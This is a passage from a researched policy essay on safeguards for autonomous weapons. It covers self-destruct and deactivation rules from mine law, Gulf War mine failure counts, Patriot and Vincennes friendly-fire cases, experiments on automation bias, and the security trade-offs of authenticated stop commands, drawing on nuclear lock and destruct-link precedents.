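A munition that missed, failed to explode or never found a target may still be dangerous on the ground. A command can disarm it only if it still has power and a working receiver. Otherwise someone has to go to it, knowing where it is, what type it is and whether a timer is still running. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW's protocol on land mines and booby-traps, requires forces that scatter mines from a distance to record the mines' estimated area, number, types, time of laying and self-destruction period.

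GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress on mines in the 1991 Gulf War, describes how American specialists deal with failed Gator mines, which are scattered by aircraft. The longest timer setting is 15 days. The specialists add about half that time for safety, so they wait 22 days, and then normally blow up the mines where they lie, from a distance. Doing such work by hand is dangerous. In another case in the report, seven Army engineers died while clearing unexploded American bomblets from an Iraqi airfield. After the war, Army officials said it should be possible to switch conventional mines on and off, or destroy them, remotely.

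### Limits that need no signal

Before launch, a commander can also limit how long a weapon operates, where it operates and how many attacks it makes. These limits work without a radio, but each covers only part of the risk. At its cruising speed of 113 kilometres an hour, the larger Switchblade could fly about 94 kilometres in fifty minutes, so a time limit alone would leave several towns within its reach. If the commander set only a boundary, a weapon could remain in one place until the soldiers had left and the residents had come back.

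A munition that destroys itself when it attacks can attack only once. A gun, or a drone that carries several bombs, needs a counter that stops it after a set number of attacks. The number of single-use munitions launched also matters, because each one can still make a mistaken attack.

Boundaries work on a test range partly because staff keep people out of the area where the missile may fly. A commander usually cannot empty a district before using a weapon there. The boundary will keep the weapon away from a hospital in the next district, but it will not protect a family that drives into the district where the weapon is permitted. Bode and Watts recommend limits on duration and area, and also want a person to assess each target in real time.

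Built-in mechanisms deal with what is left when the time runs out. *Amended Protocol II* defines three of them:

- Self-destruction: an automatic mechanism destroys the munition.
- Self-neutralisation: an automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable.
- Self-deactivation: a component that the munition needs, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly.

Self-destruction removes the weapon, but the explosion may happen while someone is standing beside it. Neutralisation and deactivation avoid the explosion but leave explosives on the ground for someone to clear.

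### The mine-law precedents

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 banned free-floating contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes had to do so when they missed their target. Diplomats thus agreed that a weapon should become harmless on its own once nobody controls it.

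Land mines are a reasonable comparison for autonomous weapons. The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) describes them as "capable of autonomously delaying or killing the enemy". But a mine does not move in search of targets, so mine law offers little guidance on keeping a moving weapon inside an area.

The convention applied only if every belligerent had joined it. The law article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since it was signed, although it has influenced customary law. Its wording also covered only contact mines, so it left out the influence mines that navies adopted later, which respond to a passing ship without touching it. A rule that named today's kinds of drone could go out of date in the same way.

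*Amended Protocol II* requires, in its technical annex, that remotely delivered anti-personnel mines be designed so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still functions as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an aircraft scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them become active. All 1,000 may still be live on day 29. After day 30, up to 100 may remain because their self-destruct mechanisms failed. By day 120 only one may still work, so the back-up has to disable at least 99 of those 100. The disabled mines still contain explosives. These limits are design rates, so two or three mines in a particular field could still work by chance even if the design complies with the rule.

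The protocol is looser on anti-vehicle mines. It requires remotely delivered ones to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no failure rate for them. States could also delay compliance for older stocks of anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force.

Many governments later decided that timers were not enough. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines makes no exception for mines that destroy themselves. The United States, which never joined the treaty, announced two transfers of self-destructing anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) calls the acquisition a serious violation by Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

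### Did the mechanisms work?

The best-documented test is the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines with timers of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The defence department told GAO that the self-destruct mechanism worked 99.99 per cent of the time. It had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none were still live at the end. With no failures in so many trials, the true failure rate under proving-ground conditions is unlikely to be above about one in 22,000. GAO also found much worse figures in the Army's own documents.

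| Source of the rate, as given by GAO | Failure rate | Failures among 1,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Defence department's claim for self-destruction | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2–5% | 20–50 |
| Army study, 2000: artillery-fired anti-tank mine, short timer | Over 7% | Over 70 |
| Army study, 2000: the same mine, long timer | Over 10% | Over 100 |

The rates may not measure quite the same thing, because a "dud" can be a mine that never armed. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but GAO lists only one of these as a hazardous dud and 24 as mines that had not armed. A treaty that sets a failure rate therefore has to define what counts as a failure.

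Battlefield evidence suggests a higher failure rate than claimed, though it is disputed. Kuwait paid an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of seven sectors after the war, and the company reported 1,977 American mines that had failed to self-destruct. GAO calculated that, at the claimed rate, there should have been about 12 such failures among all the mines used in the war.

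The Department of Defense replied that the company had misidentified ordnance. It pointed out that the count included 746 artillery-fired anti-tank mines, although American forces had fired only 432. That is a serious discrepancy, but excluding every mine of that type still leaves 1,231, about a hundred times the expected total. The department's own project manager had visited the clearance work and judged its records thorough and accurate, and the department gave GAO no alternative count.

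Still, the count does not give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many mines fell in that sector. The rate was 1.7 per cent if all 118,000 did, well within the 10 per cent that *Amended Protocol II* later allowed for anti-personnel mines, but nearly 12 per cent if only a seventh did. The count also does not show whether the mines met the 120-day standard, because a mine that failed to explode may have had a dead battery by the time the company found it. Some former employees believed that Gator mines were exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and suspected that the desert heat was the cause.

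Terrain plausibly explains the gap between the proving ground and Kuwait. According to the field manuals that GAO cites, these mines become less reliable on sand, vegetation, hillsides, snow and hard surfaces. Autonomous weapons will have different mechanisms, so the percentages do not apply to them. But the Gulf War figures suggest that regulators should ask for failure rates measured in realistic conditions before they accept a timer as a safeguard.

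Mines from the same family were apparently used again in March 2026. Four munitions experts cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said photographs from a residential area near Shiraz, Iran, showed American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines. Iranian state media reported several deaths, some after people handled the devices. US Central Command declined to comment to CBS News (2026). Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that the self-destruct setting could make a mine explode hours or days later beside someone unaware of it. In April, Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether the United States had used the mines and what precautions it took against failures.

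### What would satisfy the deactivation clause?

A munition with a timer but no receiver would satisfy the December 2025 deactivation clause because the clause uses "and/or". A munition with a wave-off command but no timer would also satisfy it, even though nothing would make that munition safe if its receiver failed.

The GGE on LAWS text might allow an even weaker design, because it also accepts self-deactivation without defining it. If states borrowed the definition from *Amended Protocol II*, a manufacturer could argue that any munition that needs a battery deactivates itself when the battery runs out. Most small drones would then already comply with the clause. The clause also sets no maximum failure rate, so a self-destruct mechanism that worked half the time would count as much as one that worked 999 times in 1,000.

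The limits on duration, area and number of engagements in the same paragraph fill some of these gaps, though they too are only recommendations. For example, a munition with a ten-minute limit and a boundary around an empty airfield may not need a stop command.

Replacing "and/or" with "and" would require both a stop command and a built-in mechanism, even in a missile with a two-minute flight. A receiver on such a missile might add cost and a new point of attack while giving the crew little time to use it. Drafters could instead require a stop command only for weapons that stay active beyond a fixed number of minutes, and set a tested failure rate for the mechanism that disables the weapon. The one-hour limit of 1907 and the failure rates of 1996 are precedents for such numbers.

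## Do people who can stop a weapon do so in time?

An air defence crew that detects an incoming missile 9 kilometres away has 30 seconds until impact if the missile flies at 300 metres per second, and 10 seconds if it flies at 900. The crew cannot use all of that time to decide. For example, the radar and computer might need three seconds to track and classify the object, and the crew might have to destroy it at least 1.5 kilometres away with an interceptor that takes two seconds to get there.

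| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 30 s | 10 s |
| Less the missile's last 1.5 km | 5 s | 1.7 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 2 s | 2 s |
| Less tracking and classification | 3 s | 3 s |
| Left for the crew | 20 s | 3.3 s |

The faster missile flies three times as fast but leaves the crew only a sixth of the time, because the delays in the crew's equipment stay the same. In twenty seconds an operator might notice the alert, check whether the object answers an identification signal, ask headquarters about friendly flights and still prevent the launch. In three seconds the operator can do little more than accept or reject the computer's classification, which is why Singapore's delegate in Geneva doubted that anyone could intervene meaningfully in air defence.

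The operator also has to be alert when the countdown starts. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant while monitoring a machine that nearly always works. When something goes wrong, they notice it later and take longer to regain control than people who were running the system themselves.

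Slower weapons leave more time for each target, but they make it tempting to have one person supervise many weapons. Suppose each loitering munition proposes a target every five minutes on average, and a proper check takes 20 seconds. With ten munitions, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time. If the proposals arrive at random, the chance that another munition will propose a target during any given check is about 45 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for two munitions. If the weapons attack unless someone vetoes the attack, the time to veto the second attack runs out while the operator is still checking the first target.

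*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises this problem for fighter pilots who would supervise several drones while flying their own aircraft. If a drone's software quickly produced a list of targets, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. This forecast is plausible, but it is not a measured result.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

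During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence.

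The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. The crew could hardly have gathered more evidence in ten seconds, but they would have had a real opportunity to do so in a minute. Waiting would still have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile, and the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

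The British board did not single out the crew. It listed faults that went back well before that minute:

- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so a Tornado's ordinary descent matched them.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
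- The battery had not loaded one of the sets of IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, of which its crew were unaware.
- The Patriot crew's training had concentrated on generic threats, with too little on recognising false alarms.

The ministry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, by which it means that the battery was working largely cut off from its headquarters. The American investigation reached a similar conclusion about the crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that investigators found no negligence.

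Commanders then ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a second look before the system could fire. Hawley (2017) describes how this precaution failed in April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

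The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official finding differently, saying that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. On either account, several people could have questioned the track. Adding people to a decision gives limited protection if they all rely on the same wrong data.

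A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, criticised the IFF equipment, the poor exchange of information between air defence systems and an operating protocol that was "largely automatic". Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. At that ratio, even a classifier that mislabelled just one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. Operators who had learned to trust the system would have had little reason to suspect that so many alarms were false.

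The task force recommended more operator oversight and control. But it judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Requiring slow, careful approval of every shot would have risked some of that protection.

### When people misread good data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favour of their own incorrect judgement.

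The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that sailors had reported the aircraft descending towards them, although the ship's recordings showed it climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport. The data were largely correct, but the crew had to put them together while fighting Iranian gunboats.

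The crew that shot down the airliner had several minutes, much longer than most missile defence allows, so a longer countdown alone would not have solved the problem. The Tornado's loss supports giving people more power to question a machine, but the airliner's loss shows that they may misuse that power. An override that only lets people stop an attack could not have caused the airliner's loss, but broader control that also lets them start an attack the data do not support can cause such errors.

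Such mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. A Navy investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed (Seck 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that there was a near miss involving a second jet and that some of the causes were systemic.

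### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each participant identified ten aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an enemy's, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

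In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it.

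These differences are fairly small, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. On average, participants identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so many had good reason to listen to someone else. People who are good at recognising aircraft may behave differently.

Kahn and colleagues therefore gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2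 per cent, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores.

The researchers also classified about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups as algorithm aversion, because the participant did not switch in response to correct advice. Judging by the number of rounds in the analysis, this figure seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI, so it probably overstates distrust.

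*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments using a replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's output reduced the aversion.

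Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describe what appears to be the same study in more detail. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, but more detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but warned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

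This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence about a tired operator who has seen the system get the last two hundred cases right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators might therefore supervise a more reliable weapon less attentively. Explanations that make people more willing to approve strikes help only if the recommendations are sound.

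Other studies give mixed evidence on whether people defer to machines. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. By contrast, in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, no participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. This is weak evidence that they didn't, since people may not notice when they defer to a machine.

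People may rely on a machine most when they can't work out the answer themselves, which would fit several of these results. In the nine-country study, participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. The Patriot crew in Kuwait were in a similar position to the weaker participants, because they could not see the Tornado and had little information besides the system's classification.

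### Brief checks of targets in Gaza

Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported in April 2024 that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

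The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify it met the legal criteria. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, also think the accounts of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

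If the original report is right, the checks could not have done much. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 targets in an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong at the reported error rate. Confirming that a target is male would catch some of these errors, but not a male civil servant with the same name as a fighter. If Kahn and colleagues are right, longer checks might not have helped much either, because the commanders had already decided how much uncertainty to tolerate.

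Lavender was decision support, not an autonomous weapon, but the case is relevant to the override because requiring approval only restrains a weapon if the person approving has enough time and information to refuse, and if superiors accept refusals. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the underlying problem lies in institutions, not software, because doctrine, command climate and how a military evaluates its staff determine whether they treat judgement as an obligation or as "friction to be minimized".

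### Does the override only move the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. For autonomous weapons, the worry is that a government could satisfy a rule on human control by giving someone a stop button and three seconds to use it, then hold that person responsible for not pressing it.

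The F/A-18 case fits this argument fairly well. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley thought this unwarranted and a product of hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley also criticizes the American requirement for "positive human control" over such systems, which in practice could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

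The Tornado case fits Elish's argument less well. The investigators cleared the crew of negligence, and the British board and the Defense Science Board attributed much of what went wrong to software, equipment, doctrine and training. An inquiry can therefore find causes beyond the operator's actions, at least when an ally has lost an aircraft and has its own investigators. Even if Elish is right, a weak override could still be useful, because stopping only one mistaken attack in ten would save lives. The danger is that having an override makes a government willing to use a weapon it would otherwise have considered too risky.

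### What might help the operator

Defenders of human control reply that militaries can help operators do better, and they most often suggest training. The West Point results are consistent with this, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the test three years later. The adjusted estimates account for the difference in initial skill but not the difference in timing.

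When the Army tested revised Patriot software after the war, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that led to them were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley wrote in 2007. The test unit had completed its training without reaching the required standard, so the results reflect poor training more than the limits of what well-trained crews can do. Ten years later Hawley reported that the Army was teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but had not made their training much longer and still moved people on before they became proficient.

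Some experimental evidence suggests that better interfaces help. In the Israeli study, the information on the screen changed people's decisions, but the published summaries report how willing participants were to approve strikes, not how often their decisions were right. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the most effective designs encourage users to verify a recommendation independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. The F/A-18 case shows how much harm an ambiguous command can do. The tactical director gave what seemed to be an order to prepare, but it had the effect of an order to fire.

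Some evidence also supports giving each operator fewer weapons. In a simulation that Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel redirected cruise missiles in flight, and their performance dropped significantly when they had to manage 16 missiles. The researchers suggested that performance falls when operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time, which is close to the workload in the ten-munition example above. But they measured how well people reassigned missiles to new targets, not how many mistaken attacks a supervisor would catch. The safe number of weapons may be much lower if each target needs a careful look.

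Decisions made before launch do not require anyone to react within a minute. In the Tornado case, planners could have narrowed the computer's criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have, routed returning aircraft away from the batteries and made sure every battery had the right codes. The evidence comes from reconstructing an accident rather than from a controlled trial, but it is fairly strong because the British board could identify how each fault had contributed. These measures would not cover every surprise, such as an airliner that leaves its planned route to avoid a storm.

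After the second shooting, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they also launched no more missiles during the campaign. According to Hawley, a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get such approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out whether the restriction would have left the troops undefended.

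## Can the stop command be protected against hacking and forgery?

A supervisor who decides in time still depends on the override channel, the communication link and equipment that carry the stop command to the weapon. Suppose an officer sees a school bus pull up beside the lorry that a loitering munition is about to attack, and presses the stop button. The command must reach the munition without being altered on the way, for example by someone changing which munition it addresses. The munition must be able to verify that the command came from someone authorised to give it. The munition itself must also be free of tampering, or it might receive a valid command and fail to act on it.

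An enemy might want to keep a weapon attacking after its owner has tried to stop it, perhaps because a massacre would discredit the owner. Probably more often in war, an enemy would want to stop a weapon that its owner wants to keep using. Safeguards against a false stop can interfere with a genuine one, so security engineers cannot simply add as many as possible.

### What each kind of protection can do

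Cryptography can show who sent a command and whether anyone has changed it. The sender's equipment uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and the receiver checks that the code matches. Without the key, nobody can realistically produce a matching code, and changing the message makes the check fail. This check is called authentication. AeroVironment advertises encrypted data links for its Switchblade munitions, but encryption, which hides what a message says, does not by itself prove who sent it.

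Stopping an enemy from watching a drone's video and stopping it from giving the drone orders are separate problems, and a military can solve one without solving the other. In 2009 American officials acknowledged that insurgents in Iraq had watched live video from US drones over unencrypted links, but the officials had no evidence that the insurgents could control the aircraft.

Authentication proves only that the sender had the key, so it cannot distinguish a commander from a thief who stole the commander's key, or from an officer who sends the command at gunpoint. Somebody also has to decide who gets a key. In early September 2026 the GGE's chair said, according to a UN transcript, that the people who exercise control over an autonomous weapon may not be the people in the broader chain of command. A battalion commander could therefore have the authority to stop an attack but not the equipment,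 while the operator who has the equipment waits for permission.

Authentication also cannot help when jamming blocks the stop command, because the munition receives nothing to check. It can make a poor link slightly less reliable, because a receiver that accepts only intact messages will discard a genuine stop command that static has damaged.

Physical protection makes equipment harder to open, copy or modify. It matters most for weapons that an enemy might capture, since an enemy who recovers a crashed drone can study it for months. An independent safety circuit is a separate set of components that can stop the weapon even if the main computer has crashed or someone has altered its software. Test ranges have long used separate circuits of this kind to end missile flights. However, the circuit gives an enemy another target to attack, and it needs its own way to verify that a command is genuine.

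| Requirement | Cryptography | Physical protection | Independent safety circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command arrives | No help against a blocked signal | Protects the equipment, not the signal | Helps if the main computer fails, not if the signal is blocked |
| An authorised person sent it | Shows that the sender had the key | Makes the key harder to steal | No help by itself |
| Nobody altered it | Reveals changes | Little help once the signal is in the air | No help by itself |
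| Unaltered equipment obeys it | Can reveal unapproved software | Makes alteration harder | Can act even if the main computer does not |

### Why strict protection can backfire

If an army sends fifty munitions towards an enemy's tanks and all fifty accept the same stop key, an enemy who steals the key can stop them all. The army can reduce this risk by giving the key to fewer people, requiring two of them to agree, or making the weapon reject commands after several failed attempts. But each measure also makes it more likely that an officer who sees a school bus near the target will be unable to stop the attack.

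The harm from a false stop depends on the weapon. If an enemy stops a single loitering munition, its owner loses the munition and perhaps the chance to hit that target, but stopping a ship's automatic gun while a missile is approaching may lead to the loss of the ship. A navy therefore has good reason to protect the gun's stop function more strictly, although the ship's crew, unlike the operators of a distant munition, can also walk over to the equipment and cut its power.

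Nuclear planners call a version of this conflict the "always/never" problem. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. A lock that prevents unauthorised use can fail and block authorised use, but making a weapon easier to launch also makes it easier for the wrong person to launch. An override's stop command must likewise always work for the right person and never for anyone else.

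### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States already had about 20,000 nuclear weapons when it began fitting PALs to those it kept overseas in the 1960s. It did so partly because members of Congress had found American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe with very few American guards. The physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) wrote in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that the locks separated possession of a weapon from permission to use it.

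The Navy resisted coded locks on its nuclear weapons for decades. It argued that they were unnecessary and would weaken deterrence, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. It relied instead on procedures, such as requiring several officers to take part in a launch. Some independent experts were worried because the Navy was putting nuclear cruise missiles on many of its smaller ships, which gave more sailors access to them. The case against locks was strongest for submarines, which might be out of contact after an attack on Washington and never receive the code. The government still decided in the 1990s to add coded controls to the missile submarines.

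Users can also defeat a safeguard they dislike. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear forces, kept the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this to Congress. If Blair was right, the locks provided no protection for years, and an inspector who checked only that they existed would have missed the problem.

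Permissive action links (PALs), the code locks on nuclear weapons, are an encouraging precedent for control over weapons, but they solve an easier problem than an override does. If communications are cut, a nuclear weapon with a PAL stays locked, while an autonomous weapon in flight continues its attack because the stop command cannot reach it. A rule that an operator must approve each attack is a closer equivalent of a PAL.

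### Frankel's proposal for stopping a missile in flight

Frankel's 1990 article proposed something much closer to an override, "destructive action links" that would let a country destroy its own nuclear missile after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Range safety officers could already destroy test missiles, but not missiles with nuclear warheads. Frankel also pointed to a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon involved in such an accident. Frankel found no sign that the United States had fielded a way to do this or officially studied one.

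The system would detect the launch, inform a control centre, let the proper authority decide, send a coded command to the missile and tell the threatened country what was happening. That last step matters because a government that sees a missile coming may retaliate before it lands. Disarming the warhead silently would have been the cheapest method, but Frankel thought the threatened country would need to see proof that the warhead was gone. Even an ordinary explosion might not convince it, since someone could stage one that left the warhead intact.

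The proposal met an objection that General Thomas Power, a former head of Strategic Air Command, had already raised. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* recounts that he opposed any recall or self-destruct mechanism because people with inside knowledge could use it to "dud" the weapon. Amida also quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who writes that Strategic Air Command refused to put the mechanism on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to blow them all up in flight.

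Frankel makes a convincing case that an enemy would be very unlikely to guess the destruct code. The code would be a random number of 32 binary digits, so there would be about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing correctly would be about one in 43 million. Because each code would be random, someone who intercepted an old one would learn nothing about the next.

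Theft of the codes is harder to rule out. Frankel noted that a spy at one missile field could reach the codes for only a small part of the arsenal, but that the risk increased further up the chain of command, where more codes would be in one place. One remedy was to split each code among several centres, so that a thief would need more than one piece. The system could accept any two pieces out of three, for example, so that losing one centre would not block a rightful command.

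To see what splitting gains, suppose that each centre has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable in time and a 1 per cent chance of losing its piece to a spy, and that all these events are independent.

| Pieces needed | Chance that a rightful command gets through | Chance that a thief has enough |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | 97% | About 1 in 3,400 |

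The numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the three centres being independent. One traitor with access to all three, or one fault in equipment they share, would undo most of the benefit. But the numbers show that a command can be made more secure without becoming less available.

None of this removes the risk entirely. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". Frankel therefore added a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. A government that had irrevocably decided on nuclear war could send this code to make a stolen destruct code useless.

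The addition answers Power's objection, but only by giving up the override in wartime. It also creates a second code that must be protected from theft. A rogue officer with this disable code could launch a missile that nobody could call back, which is why Frankel suggested keeping such codes high in the chain of command even if lower levels received authority to launch.

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they were extremely uncomfortable with the proposal, mainly because it would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. Forced to choose, they somewhat preferred it to a PAL because it would not stop a commander from firing. This preference is odd from a safety point of view, because preventing a launch is more dependable than reversing one. It suggests that military users may accept an override more readily if it doesn't limit their own authority.

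Another worry was that leaders would be tempted to launch sooner if they could call a missile back. Frankel estimated that this ability would give them about 20 more minutes to check whether an apparent attack was real, and presented this partly as an advantage, because a threat to launch on warning would become more credible. A president might also use it to "play chicken", though Frankel thought the history of the previous forty years made that unrealistic. But the incentive is real, and it resembles the danger that a government will use a doubtful autonomous weapon because someone has a stop button.

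The idea persisted after the Cold War. Cole (2001) reported that Sam Nunn, a former US senator, had proposed putting self-destruct devices on the nuclear missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries, as a cheaper and more effective protection against accidental launches than missile defence. No nuclear state has announced adopting them.

### How far the nuclear precedent applies

The biggest difference between intercontinental missiles and small munitions is the time available to stop them. Frankel allowed ten minutes for the destruct signal to reach a missile, enough to repeat each code six times. The operator of a small munition in its final dive may have only a few seconds, so a procedure that needs two centres to agree would often take too long. That procedure might still work for recalling a group of munitions that will be searching for another hour.

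Frankel also assumed that most accidental launches would happen while communications were intact. He calculated that a satellite transmitter of about 12 watts could reach the missiles, but he allowed only for ordinary receiver noise, not for jamming. Autonomous weapons are more likely to need their override in the middle of a war, while an enemy is jamming the signal. Their override would therefore lose most of its value if a commander switched it off once fighting began, as Frankel's disable code was meant to do.

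A false stop usually matters much less, however, than it did for Strategic Air Command, which feared losing the country's deterrent. An army that loses one munition to a forged command can launch another. The military case against an override is therefore weaker for an individual weapon, but it is nearly as strong for a force of ten thousand identical drones, because one stolen key or shared software flaw could ground them all at once. An air force that relied on such drones would fear a false stop much as Power did.

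### What governments require

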